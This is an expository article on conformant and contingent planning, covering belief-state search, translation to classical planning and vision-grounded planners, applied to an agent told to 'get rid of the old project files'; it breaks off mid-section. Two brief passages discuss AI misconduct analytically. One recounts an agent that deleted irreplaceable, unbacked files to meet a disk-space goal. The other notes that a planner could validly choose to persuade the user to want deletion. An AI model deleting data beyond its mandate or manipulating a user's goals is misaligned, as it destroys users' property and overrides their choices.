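# Conformant and contingent planning for agents whose objective is ambiguous

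## What planners mean by a state, a goal and a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, the actions an agent can take and the outcome somebody wants, and looks for a course of action that leads from that situation to that outcome. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to the need, in about 1966, to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey, in 1971, and a simplified form of the STRIPS notation is still a common way to write planning problems.

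In classical planning, the simplest form, the agent knows where it starts, what each action will do and what its goal is. In conformant and contingent planning, the agent may not know where it starts or what each action will do. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works in every case the agent considers possible, and a contingent plan branches on what the agent learns along the way. Researchers developed both to handle uncertainty about the world, but the goal can also be uncertain, because people give instructions in ordinary words that often fit several precise goals.

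### States, actions and classical plans

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, at the model's level of detail. It is usually a list of the true facts, and any fact not on the list counts as false.

In an example with old project files on a company's shared drive, three facts matter: whether the drive holds a copy, whether an archive holds a copy, and whether outsiders can read the files. At the start, the drive holds the only copy and outsiders can read it. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, but two are impossible because outsiders can reach the files only through the drive. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, leave such combinations in the model and write the actions so that none leads from a possible state to an impossible one.

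An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Everything else stays as it was. In the notation that Aiello and Georgievski use, an action *a* comes with three lists, pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The agent can apply it in a state *s* when *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and the next state is

*s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*).

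For the project files there are five actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| archive | the drive holds a copy | adds an archive copy |
| delete | none | removes the drive copy and outside access |
| unpublish | none | removes outside access |
| shred | none | removes the archive copy |
| ask | none | leaves the files alone; returns the user's answer |

A goal is a condition on states, and every state that meets it is a goal state. A planner ignores any difference between goal states that the goal does not mention. If the goal is only that the drive contain none of these files, a state with an archive copy and a state without one are equally good.

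A classical plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state and in which each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a person inside a locked house who wants to be outside with the keys. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. Unlocking the door cannot come first because its precondition, having the keys, is false until the person gets them. A sequence that meets these conditions is a plan even if it is longer than necessary. Ghallab and colleagues reserve "optimal" for a plan whose actions have the lowest total cost.

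Planners work from lists of facts and general action templates because writing out every state and action by hand soon becomes impossible. In a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single template "load this container on this truck at this place" covers 45 million actions.

These definitions assume that the world has finitely many states and changes only when the agent acts, that each action has one predictable result, that the agent always knows the current state, and that the model does not represent time explicitly. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments meet all these assumptions. They defend such models because they are much simpler to build and use, and because the resulting errors may be tolerable if they are rare and mild. They also point out that an agent in such a world hardly needs to observe it, because it can work out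 the current state from the starting state and its past actions.

### When the agent does not know the state

An action has a nondeterministic effect when several results are possible and the agent cannot choose among them. The model then gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states without probabilities. In a harbour example from Nau's (2025) lecture slides, *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, the action "park" puts a container in one of two parking areas, or in a transit area if both are full. Nau says a designer might leave out probabilities because nobody knows them or because the designer wants a guarantee that covers every outcome, including unlikely ones.

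Planning problems also differ in how much the agent can see. Under full observability it sees the exact state after every action, and under no observability it sees nothing once it has started. Under partial observability, some facts stay hidden unless the agent takes a sensing action, which is an action that returns information. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) gives the example of a Mars rover that cannot tell from a distance which rocks hold an interesting mineral, but can drive up to one and switch on a detector. Its formalism lets one action both change the world and return information, though Brafman and Shani note that in the standard test problems every action does only one or the other. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), on robots for maintenance and logistics on the Moon, separates the two kinds in its definition,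 listing actions that change things apart from actions that only reveal them. Among the file actions, "ask" is the only sensing action.

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of the set of possible states, which is called its belief state. The standard example is the bomb in the toilet puzzle. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) works through a version with clogging. One of two packages contains an armed bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms the bomb. Dunking either package may clog the toilet, nothing can go into a clogged toilet, and flushing clears it. The agent does not know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet starts out clogged, and it can observe nothing. The goal is a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet.

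| Step | States still possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | four: bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged |
| flush | two: bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear |
| dunk package 1 | four: bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2; toilet clear or clogged |
| flush | two: bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2; toilet clear |
| dunk package 2 | four: bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged |
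| flush | two: bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear |

The agent never finds out where the bomb was. It finishes with two possible states, and that is fine, because both are goal states.

An agent may take an action only if the action's preconditions hold in every state in its belief state. The plan therefore opens with a flush, because the agent cannot dunk anything while the toilet might be clogged. Cimatti and Roveri call plans that ignore this rule "reckless", and give the example of starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

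Sensing shrinks a belief state in a different way. When the agent receives an observation, it removes every state that would have produced a different one.

### Conformant, contingent and strong cyclic plans

A conformant plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from every possible starting state and that always ends in a goal state, whatever effects the actions turn out to have. If *I* is the set of possible starting states and *G* the set of goal states, each action must be applicable in the belief state in which the agent takes it, and the belief state that the whole sequence produces from *I* must be a subset of *G*. The six-row table above is a check of this kind.

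A contingent plan is a tree. Brafman and Shani put an action at each node and an outgoing edge for each observation the action could return. The agent takes the action at the root, follows the edge that matches what it observes, and repeats this at the next node. The tree is a solution only if following it reaches the goal from every possible starting state.

Two versions of the bomb puzzle in *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge* (Goldman and Boddy, 1996) show when an agent needs a contingent plan rather than a conformant one. In the first version, the agent can put both packages in the toilet, so dunking both is a conformant plan. In the second, there is room for only one package, and the agent has a bomb detector. No fixed sequence of actions is safe in this version, because the agent would have to pick a package without knowing which one holds the bomb. It has to inspect one package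 first and then choose which to dunk.

*Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) recommends contingent plans when sensing takes few resources and acting takes many or is dangerous, and conformant plans when sensing is difficult or impossible. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a surgical instrument is sterile but simple to sterilise it regardless. The paper also mentions a patient who has one of several diseases. Nobody can determine which, so the patient needs a course of drugs that covers all of them without bad interactions. This case is closer to an ambiguous instruction than the bomb example is, because a treatment meant for one possible disease can do harm if the patient has another.

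A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the nondeterministic actions do, and a contingent plan, as the term is used here, is strong. Sometimes no strong plan exists, because an action can fail any number of times. A strong cyclic plan allows loops such as "try to pick up the block until it works". *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) requires that every execution always have some possibility of ending, and that it end at the goal if it ends at all. The agent therefore never enters a dead end, a situation from which it cannot reach the goal, but there is no limit on how long it may loop.

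The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption, usually called fairness, that if an attempt can succeed, it will not keep failing forever. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature. Ghallab and colleagues are wary of relying on fairness where safety is at stake. They observe that repeatedly pressing an unreliable power button will eventually turn a device on, but not if the button is broken. A plan to repeat a question until the user answers has the same weakness, because the user may never answer.

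Conformant and contingent planning were studied before they had those names. Cimatti and Roveri trace the conformant problem to Michie's "blind robot" of 1974, a machine without sensors that could start anywhere in a room and needs one program that works from every position. The earliest branching planner that Smith and Weld list is Warplan-C, from 1976. Sources disagree about who first used the word "conformant". *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) credits Smith and Weld, while Cimatti and Roveri cite Goldman and Boddy, who wrote of conformant or "fail-safe" plans two years before Smith and Weld. Goldman and Boddy give the example of what they call conformant motion, in which an agent moves toward an obstacle far enough to reach it from any possible starting point, and so knows where it ends up without knowing where it began.

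The other terms settled at about the same time. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a paper on planning for business software, credits weak plans, which may reach the goal but do not guarantee it, to Cimatti and coworkers in 1997. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso followed with two papers in 1998. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* gave a procedure for finding strong plans, and *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* used strong cyclic plans, which work by trial and error, where no strong plan existed. *Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld, Anderson and Smith, 1998) presented a contingent planner that distinguished sensing a fact from changing it.

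### One instruction, three readings

Suppose a user tells an agent to "get rid of the old project files". These are the files described above, which are on the shared drive, have no archive copy and are open to outsiders. The agent knows all this and what each of its actions will do. Nothing is uncertain in the planner's usual sense, but the agent does not know which goal the user's sentence expresses.

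A reading is one precise goal that an ambiguous instruction might express. Here there are three:

- **R1, free the drive.** The drive holds no copy. Whether an archive copy exists does not matter.
- **R2, end outside access but keep a copy.** Outsiders cannot read the files, and either the drive or the archive still holds them.
- **R3, destroy every copy.** Neither the drive nor the archive holds the files.

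Each one could come from a different user, and all three users might type the same sentence. The first has run out of storage, the second has just discovered that strangers can open the folder, and the third may have promised a client that nothing would be kept after the project.

Each reading on its own is a classical problem that one action solves, so the only difficulty is that the agent does not know which problem to solve. The agent deletes under R1 and R3, and unpublishes under R2. Deleting is enough under R3 because the drive copy happens to be the only one.

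The agent's candidate set is the set of readings it still treats as possible. At the start, it contains R1, R2 and R3. A plan is acceptable under a reading if it meets the goal set by that reading, and it need not be the best plan for that reading. For example, a plan that frees the drive in three actions is acceptable even if one action would have been enough. An acceptable plan may therefore be one that no single user would have chosen. The agent can also ask the user a question, but this takes up the user's time, and the user may not answer.

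Can one plan be acceptable under R1, R2 and R3? If so, how much computation would it take, how many questions would the agent have to ask the user, and how much work would be left undone?

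## Finding one action sequence that works in every case

A classical planner looks for a path from one state to another, and a conformant planner can look for a path from one belief state to another. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2016) give the example of a spy fleeing through a hotel. She has a map but has lost track of whether she is at place 2 or place 3. Going right takes her from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 4. Going up takes her from 2 to 6, from 3 to 7, or from 4 to 8. Only places 4, 7 and 8 are safe. Neither move alone is enough, because each leaves her in danger if she started at 2. Going right and then up works, because the first move takes her to 3 or 4 and the second takes her to 7 or 8.

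### Searching over belief states

A conformant planner searches a graph in which each node is a belief state. Each node has an outgoing edge for every action whose preconditions hold in all the states in that belief state. The search starts from the set of possible starting states and stops when it reaches a belief state that contains only goal states.

This graph can be enormous. Three yes-or-no facts give 8 states and 255 non-empty sets of states, and five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) lists this doubly exponential growth among the main obstacles to a fast conformant planner. Yu and colleagues note that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it harder than classical planning.

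In *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, Palacios and Geffner (2009) say that any planner of this kind needs a compact way to store belief states and a good heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a belief state is from the goal. One simple heuristic is the number of states in a belief state, with smaller counts taken to be closer to the goal. In the bomb puzzle with the clogging toilet, the count along a correct plan goes 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, so it is nearly useless there as a measure of progress.

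Cimatti and Roveri attack the storage problem with symbolic model checking, a technique that engineers use to verify circuit designs. Their search runs backwards from the goal. For each action, the planner computes the states in which the agent can take the action and from which every possible result lies in the target set. It then treats each set it has found as a new target. This is one chain of that search for the bomb puzzle:

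| Plan so far | States from which it is certain to work |
|---|---|
| no actions | bomb disarmed, toilet clear |
| flush | bomb disarmed |
| dunk 1, flush | toilet clear, and bomb disarmed or in package 1 |
| flush, dunk 1, flush | bomb disarmed or in package 1 |
| dunk 2, flush, dunk 1, flush | toilet clear |
| flush, dunk 2, flush, dunk 1, flush | every state |

The last row includes all four possible starting states, so the search stops. In the same round, it also finds the mirror-image plan, which dunks package 1 first. The search drops any plan whose set of states it has already found, such as flushing twice. Because the planner tries all shorter plans first, it returns a shortest conformant plan. The number of belief states is finite, so if a round produces no new ones and no plan has been found, the planner has proved that no conformant plan exists.

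Cimatti and Roveri store the sets as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a network of yes-or-no tests on individual facts that ends in "true" or "false", with identical parts stored only once. Its size depends on how regular the set is, not directly on how many members it has. The diagram for the four starting states of the bomb puzzle needs a single test, whether the bomb is disarmed. One operation on the diagrams computes the backward step for all actions at once.

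Each round of a conformant search produces many belief states. Cimatti and Roveri label each state with the plans that work from it, which lets one diagram hold a whole round. The diagram can become much larger if it tests the facts in a bad order, and some sets need exponentially large diagrams in any order. Even so, their planner CMBP beat the three rival planners they tested on every problem that allowed a comparison, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

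### Turning ignorance into ordinary facts

Palacios and Geffner translate the conformant problem into a classical one and solve it with an existing classical planner and its heuristics, so they don't have to search over belief states. The actions in their problems have conditional effects, such as "if *q* is true, *r* becomes true", and the only uncertainty is about the starting state.

The basic translation, K0, replaces each fact *L* with two facts. K*L* means that the agent knows *L* to be true, and K¬*L* means that it knows *L* to be false. If neither holds, *L* is unknown. The starting state of the new problem is certain, because the agent either knows a fact at the start or does not. An action that required *L* now requires K*L*, and a goal *L* becomes K*L*.

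Each conditional effect *C* → *L* turns into two rules:

- The support rule, K*C* → K*L*, adds the knowledge that *L* is true if the agent knows that *C* is true.
- The cancellation rule, ¬K¬*C* → ¬K¬*L*, deletes the knowledge that *L* is false if *C* might be true.

Without cancellation rules, the agent could go on "knowing" that a fact is false after an action that may have made it true.

Palacios and Geffner illustrate this with three facts, *p*, *q* and *r*. The agent knows that *q* is true and knows nothing about the other two. The goal is to have both *p* and *r* true. Action *a* makes *r* true if *q* is true, and makes *p* false if *p* is true. Action *b* makes *p* true if *q* is true. The translation gives these rules:

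| Original effect | Support rule | Cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: *q* → *r* | K*q* → K*r* | ¬K¬*q* → ¬K¬*r* |
| *a*: *p* → ¬*p* | K*p* → K¬*p* | ¬K¬*p* → ¬K*p* |
| *b*: *q* → *p* | K*q* → K*p* | ¬K¬*q* → ¬K¬*p* |

At the start only K*q* holds, and the translated goal is K*p* and K*r*. Taking *a* adds K*r*, because K*q* holds. The other support rule for *a* does nothing, since K*p* is false, and the cancellation rules delete nothing. K*q* and K*r* now hold but K*p* does not, so *a* alone is not a plan. Taking *b* adds K*p* and completes the goal. The sequence *a*, *b* therefore solves the classical problem, and also solves the original one from all four possible starting states.

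The reverse order fails, as it should. Taking *b* first adds K*p*, but *a* then deletes K*p* and adds K¬*p*.

Palacios and Geffner prove that K0 is sound, meaning that every plan for the translated problem is a conformant plan for the original. But it is incomplete, as the same example shows. Action *a* removes *p* if it is true and leaves it alone if it is already false, so *p* is certainly false after *a*. K0 does not handle these cases separately, so K¬*p* does not hold in the translated problem and *p* remains unknown.

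In their second example, the agent knows only that at least one of *p* and *q* is true, and it has an action that makes *q* true if *p* is true. That action alone is a conformant plan for *q*. It does not solve the K0 translation, because neither K*p* nor K*q* holds at the start and the translation cannot represent "*p* or *q*".

### Reasoning by cases

The fuller translation, which Palacios and Geffner call K(T,M), adds facts of the form K*L*/*t*, meaning that if *t* was true at the start, *L* is true now. The assumption *t* is a tag, and T is the set of all tags. The translation copies every support and cancellation rule for each tag, so the planner tracks the cases side by side.

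M is a set of merges. A merge is a list of tags, at least one of which must have been true at the start. If K*L*/*t* holds for every tag *t* on the list, a merge action adds K*L*. Merge actions exist only in the translated problem, and the planner removes them from the finished plan.

In one example, a robot must bring an object to location 3. The object starts at location 1 or 2, and the robot cannot tell which. If the robot is already holding the object, the pick-up action puts it down at the location where the action is applied. Otherwise, the action picks up the object if it is at that location and does nothing if it is not. The translation uses one tag for each starting location.

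| Action | If the object began at 1 | If the object began at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | at 1 | at 2 |
| pick up at 1 | held | at 2 |
| drop at 3 | at 3 | at 2 |
| pick up at 2 | at 3 | held |
| drop at 3 | at 3 | at 3 |

Both columns now agree, so the merge action applies and the goal holds without any assumption. The plan needs the first drop because if the robot went straight from location 1 to location 2, an object it had found at 1 would end up on the floor at 2.

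K(T,M) is sound if every tag describes something that could be true at the start and every merge covers all the possible starting states. It is also complete if each possible starting state gets its own tag. This exhaustive version works well when there are few possible starting states. The classical planner FF used it to find a plan that takes an agent from an unknown corner of a 116-by-116 grid to the centre. This took 581 seconds, while the belief-space planners POND and Conformant-FF had already run out of time on grids of 24 and 28 squares a side. The grid problem has only four possible starting states, so the result is encouraging for an instruction with three readings. The bomb puzzle with 20 packages has about a million, and the exhaustive version ran out of memory on it.

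Palacios and Geffner also extend the method to actions with several possible outcomes. They add a hidden fact that determines the outcome and whose value is unknown at the start, so uncertainty about an effect becomes uncertainty about the starting state. This is exact only if the agent takes the action once, because the same hidden fact would give the same outcome every time. For repeated actions, the planner needs either several copies of the action, each with its own hidden fact, or a reset that erases conclusions that depend on the earlier outcome.

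### Conformant width

Many problems have a huge number of starting states but need only a few tags. Palacios and Geffner measure this with a number called conformant width.

They first define when one fact is relevant to another. Roughly, *x* is relevant to *L* if *x* is in the condition of an effect that produces *L*, if *x* can block an effect that would remove *L*, or if a chain of such links connects the two. An action's preconditions do not count, because the agent must already know they hold.

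For each goal or precondition *L*, they then collect the statements about the start that are uncertain and relevant to *L*. A statement may be that at least one of several facts is true, or that *p* is either true or false. The width of *L* is the smallest number of statements that the planner must split into cases so that each case settles all the relevant ones. The width of the problem is the largest width of any goal or precondition.

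Suppose that at least one of 20 facts *x*₁ to *x*₂₀ is true, and that for each *x*ᵢ there is an action that achieves *L* if *x*ᵢ is true. There are 1,048,575 possible starting states. Splitting the single statement "at least one *x* is true" into one case per fact is enough, so the width is 1 and the translation needs 20 tags. A plan that works when only *x*₇ is true also works when other *x*s are true as well, because additional relevant facts can only help to achieve *L*. The planner can therefore skip starting states in which more than one *x* is true.

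Bounded width keeps the translation small for the same reason. If each statement lists at most *m* possibilities, splitting *i* statements gives at most *m*ⁱ cases for each goal or precondition. The number of cases and the work of finding the right statements to split both grow polynomially with the size of the problem if the width *i* is fixed, but exponentially if the width grows with the problem. The result also assumes that the starting state is described in a form that makes it easy to check what follows from it, as it is in most standard test problems.

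Palacios and Geffner list the widths of 15 families of test problems, 10 of which have width 1. The bomb puzzle has width 1 however many packages there are. In a problem about designing a sorting network, the width equals the number of bits to sort, because every bit can affect every other.

Modelling choices also affect the width. The Dispose problem, in which a robot collects objects from unknown cells of a grid and puts them in a bin, has width 1. In a variant called 1-Dispose, picking up works only if the robot's hand is empty. Whether the hand is empty depends on where all the objects are, so the width equals the number of objects.

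### How far the planners get

Palacios and Geffner built these ideas into a planner called T0. It first tries a translation that is complete for problems of width 1. If that fails, it uses a larger, fully complete translation. T0 won the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

Their later tests gave each planner two hours and 2.1 gigabytes of memory. The table shows some solving times in seconds. KACMBP is a symbolic planner that uses decision diagrams.

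| Problem | T0 | POND | Conformant-FF | KACMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open a safe with 100 possible combinations | 2.5 | failed | 1,252.4 | 8.6 |
| deliver packages from unknown places (largest case) | 2.5 | failed | 4.4 | failed |
| reach the centre of a 96-by-96 grid | 50.2 | failed | failed | 0.3 |
| reach the centre of a 120-by-120 grid | failed | failed | failed | 0.4 |
| sorting network with 10 inputs | failed | failed | could not express the goal | 0.1 |

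T0 did better than the symbolic planners on most of the test families, but much worse on grids with a completely unknown start and on sorting networks.

Conformant-FF is FF with a belief-space search added, which makes it a useful comparison for FF run on the translated problem. To reach the centre of an 8-by-8 grid, Conformant-FF evaluated 4,634 belief states, while FF evaluated only 46 states because the translation gave it a better heuristic. On a Dispose problem with three objects, the translation helped only by making each state faster to evaluate. FF found a plan after evaluating about 581,000 states in 190 seconds, while Conformant-FF timed out after fewer than 2,500.

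T0 lost the 2008 competition to CPA(H), a belief-space planner, partly because of a bug that made it use the large translation when the small one was enough. T0 solved 20 of the 90 Dispose problems, while CPA(H) solved 76. With the bug fixed, T0 solved 60, and its plans were much shorter than CPA(H)'s. On one problem, T0's plan had 470 actions and CPA(H)'s had 2,881.

Later planners generate the important cases only as they need them. *CPCES* (Grastien and Scala, 2020) starts with a small sample of the possible starting states and finds a plan that works for all of them. It then searches for a starting state from which the plan fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and plans again; otherwise, the plan is conformant. If no single plan works for the whole sample, the planner has proved that no conformant plan exists.

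Two extensions relax the original assumptions. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien, 2021) handles actions with several possible outcomes. A classical planner proposes a plan, a logic solver checks it, and a failed check adds a constraint that rules out that plan. *A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) presents an algorithm for finding a plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold, and proves the algorithm sound and complete.

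### Planning from what a camera sees

All of these planners take the set of possible starting states as given. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) obtain it from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Their system, RoVLaP, plans for a simulated household robot.

For every fact in the planning model, RoVLaP queries the vision-language model with a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. If "unknown" is the most likely answer, the fact gets a probability of 50 per cent. RoVLaP then combines each new probability with the earlier one by multiplying their odds. For example, two successive probabilities of 60 per cent give 69 per cent, and a new probability of 50 per cent leaves the earlier one unchanged.

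RoVLaP next turns the probabilities of facts into probabilities of whole states. It treats the facts as independent, rules out impossible combinations, and keeps the smallest set of most likely states whose total probability reaches a threshold θ. An off-the-shelf conformant planner then looks for a plan that works from every state in the set.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) develops this step further with an example. A robot is putting away groceries, and its vision-language model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the top shelf being clear and 0.95 to the bottom shelf being clear. If the two are independent, both shelves are clear with probability 0.57, and only the bottom one is clear with probability 0.38. These two states have a combined probability of 0.95, so they are enough when θ is 0.9. The robot puts the milk on the bottom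 shelf because that works in both states.

In one of RoVLaP's test tasks, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, and the bowl is hidden in a closed cabinet. The robot plans to open the cabinet, go to the bowl, pick it up and take it to the sink. If the bowl had been somewhere else, opening the cabinet would have done no harm. Many conformant plans include a step like this, which is necessary in one case and harmless in the others.

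Azran and colleagues compared RoVLaP with two simpler methods. In one, the vision-language model writes the plan itself. In the other, a classical planner starts from the single state that the model's answers describe. All three methods used GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of planner calls per trial.

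| Tasks | Model writes the plan | Single state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 20.0%, 7.3 calls | 40.0%, 4.4 calls | 86.7%, 2.3 calls |
| medium | 7.1%, 15.0 calls | 21.4%, 6.4 calls | 57.1%, 1.5 calls |
| hard | 33.3%, 17.4 calls | 0.0%, 10.3 calls | 66.7%, 1.9 calls |

The differences are large, but the samples may be small. The paper gives no trial counts, and its percentages would fit groups of 15, 14 and 9 trials. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from conformant planning. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid 66.7 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the single-state method. First plans from both methods were valid 50 per cent of the time on medium tasks and 22.2 per cent on hard ones, so RoVLaP's lead on medium and hard tasks must come from what it did after the first plan.

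Each plan RoVLaP makes is conformant, but the robot makes a new observation after every action. It replans if the next action has become unsafe in any state under consideration, if the set of states it planned for becomes too improbable, or if the plan runs out before the robot reaches the goal.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Azran and colleagues prove that the true state is in the set if the model's errors, summed over all facts, total less than θ. Twenty facts with an error of 0.05 each add up to 1, which is too much for any threshold. They also prove that repeated looks eventually lead to a valid plan if the model favours the correct answer by some fixed margin whenever the relevant fact is visible. A model that keeps making the same mistake violates that condition, and multiplying the odds then makes the system more confident in the mistake.

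The evaluation also leaves out several families of tasks because the conformant planner sometimes kept running without returning a plan or reporting failure. The results therefore apply to tasks on which the planner finished.

### When there is no such sequence, or only a very long one

T0's plan for the safe with 100 possible combinations is to try all 100. This works because a wrong combination does no harm. If the safe locked permanently after one wrong attempt, no fixed sequence would be certain to open it.

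A planner may be slow to recognise that no single action sequence works in every case. Cimatti and Roveri's search reports failure only after it has run out of new belief states. T0's smaller translation can have no solution even when the original problem has one, so T0 has to try the larger translation before it can report that no plan exists. RoVLaP responds to failure by lowering θ until a plan exists. This gives the robot something to do, but the planner no longer accounts for some states that were originally likely enough to include.

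In conformant motion, an agent reduces uncertainty without observing anything by moving until an obstacle must have stopped it. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of contact in both conformant and contingent planning, and notes that contingent planners can handle more uncertainty because they can also sense the contact and react to it.

The same trick solves the grid problems, but it makes the plan longer. Moves into the border have no effect, so an agent that does not know where it is can walk left and then down until it must be in the corner, then count its steps to the centre. On a 120-by-120 grid, this takes about 360 moves, and the symbolic planner MBP found a plan of 360. An agent that could see its position would need at most about 120.

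Some plans are longer than the problem requires because of the planner used. T0, for example, does not minimise plan length. On an 80-by-80 grid with the agent in an unknown corner, its plan had 1,798 moves, while MBP's had 240. On the 120-by-120 version, T0's plan grew to 3,898 moves.

In 1-Dispose, much of the plan's length comes from the problem itself. The robot cannot sense whether it has picked anything up, and it can pick up an object only with an empty hand. It therefore has to try one cell, go to the bin in case it is holding something, and come back to try the next. For a single object on an 8-by-8 grid, T0's plan has 1,316 actions, whereas a robot that could sense when its hand was full would go to the bin only once.

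## Treating an ambiguous objective as a hidden fact

The agent with the project files is unsure only about what the user wants. To use a conformant planner on "get rid of the old project files", a designer has to represent that uncertainty as uncertainty about a hidden fact.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the user's goal as a hidden part of the state for a software assistant that works alongside a person. The assistant can see the rest of the state, which is the world, and the goal stays the same until the job ends. The assistant therefore faces one of several planning problems that share the same world states, but it doesn't know which one. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) makes the same split for robots, treating the environment as known and only the user's goal as uncertain. Both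 models assign probabilities to the possible goals and update them from the user's actions. The conformant version has no probabilities, and its agent observes nothing.

### The construction

Suppose the candidate set has *n* readings, and let *G*ₖ be the goal under reading *k*. The construction changes the planning problem as follows:

- It adds *n* facts, *i*₁ to *i*ₙ, where *i*ₖ is true if reading *k* is the one the user meant.
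- Exactly one of these facts is true at the start, and the agent does not know which.
- The goal becomes "for every *k*, if *i*ₖ then *G*ₖ".
- The actions stay as they were, so none of them reads or changes any *i*ₖ.

The project files now have three possible starting states, which differ only in whether *i*₁, *i*₂ or *i*₃ is true.

Palacios and Geffner define a goal as a list of plain facts, so a planner that follows their definition cannot accept "if *i*ₖ then *G*ₖ" as a goal. Each reading *k* can instead be given a fact okₖ, which starts out false if that reading is the right one and true otherwise. A closing action, after which no other action is possible, makes okₖ true if *G*ₖ holds at that moment. The goal is then for all of ok₁ to okₙ to be true. R2 needs two conditional effects in the closing action, because a copy on the drive or in the archive is enough.

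### Why the agent has to achieve every goal at once

A plan for this problem is conformant exactly when every outcome it can have satisfies all of *G*₁ to *G*ₙ. An outcome is the final state of the world, excluding the hidden facts.

To prove this, we write each starting state as a pair (*s*, *k*), where *s* is the state of the world and *k* is the reading the user meant. We assume that every such pair is possible. No action depends on the hidden facts, so whether the agent can carry out the plan, and what outcomes the plan can have, depends on *s* and not on *k*. No action changes the hidden facts either, so a plan that starts from (*s*, *k*) ends in (*t*, *k*) for some *t*.

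In the pair (*t*, *k*), only *i*ₖ is true. The conditions for all the other readings hold automatically, because their "if" parts are false, and what remains is whether *t* satisfies *G*ₖ. If the plan is conformant, this must be so for every *k*. But the same *t* can occur with every *k*, so *t* has to satisfy all the goals. In the other direction, if every outcome satisfies all the goals, the condition "if *i*ₖ then *G*ₖ" holds whichever hidden fact is true. ∎

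The argument also covers unknown starting states and actions with several possible results, because it applies to each outcome separately.

Conformant planning over readings is therefore ordinary planning for the conjunction *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ. If the agent knows the state of the world and its actions are predictable, a designer can drop the hidden facts and give the conjunction to a classical planner.

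The same idea appears in work with other aims. In *Goal Alignment* (2023), the user has told a robot only some of the facts in the true goal, and any plan that achieves a superset of the true goal counts as a solution. Fern and colleagues use the idea in a proof, where the user's hidden goal can be any one clause of a logical formula whose clauses are joined by "and". The assistant gets a reward of 1 if that clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise, and it learns nothing useful about the clause before then. Its expected reward is 1 only if it makes every clause true.

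The assumptions affect which plans are conformant. Suppose the user could mean R3 only if a contract requires the company to destroy the files, and the agent does not know whether there is such a contract. Some pairs (*s*, *k*) are then impossible, so a plan need not satisfy R3 in the states without a contract. A plan that satisfies all the goals is still conformant, but other plans may be too.

An action whose effect depends on a hidden fact can succeed even when the readings contradict each other. If the agent can hand the folder over and let the user finish the job, the result is right under every reading, although no single outcome would be right under all of them. Actions that change a hidden fact are more worrying. If the model includes an action that persuades the user to want R1, then "persuade, delete" is a valid plan. A designer who does not want that plan has to leave the action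 out or forbid it.

### The project files again

| Plan | R1, free the drive | R2, end outside access but keep a copy | R3, destroy every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no actions | fails | fails | fails |
| delete | meets | fails | meets |
| unpublish | fails | meets | fails |
| archive, delete | meets | meets | fails |

The plan "archive, delete" satisfies both R1 and R2 in two actions, although either alone needs only one. Archiving has to come first, because after a deletion there is nothing left to archive. For R1 and R3, "delete" alone is enough, because any state that satisfies R3 also satisfies R1.

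No plan covers all three readings. R2 requires a surviving copy and R3 requires that there be none.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) reaches the two-action plan in a different way. It describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backups. The proposed remedy is a standing rule against deleting any file that has no copy on tape. When a deletion would break this rule, the planner can either drop it or archive the file as well. In the project-files example, R2 has the same effect on a planner working on R1, although nobody has written a rule about backups.

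### Contradictory, unreachable and wasteful combinations

R2 and R3 are logically incompatible. A program can detect this from the two goals alone, and new actions or a larger budget would not make them compatible.

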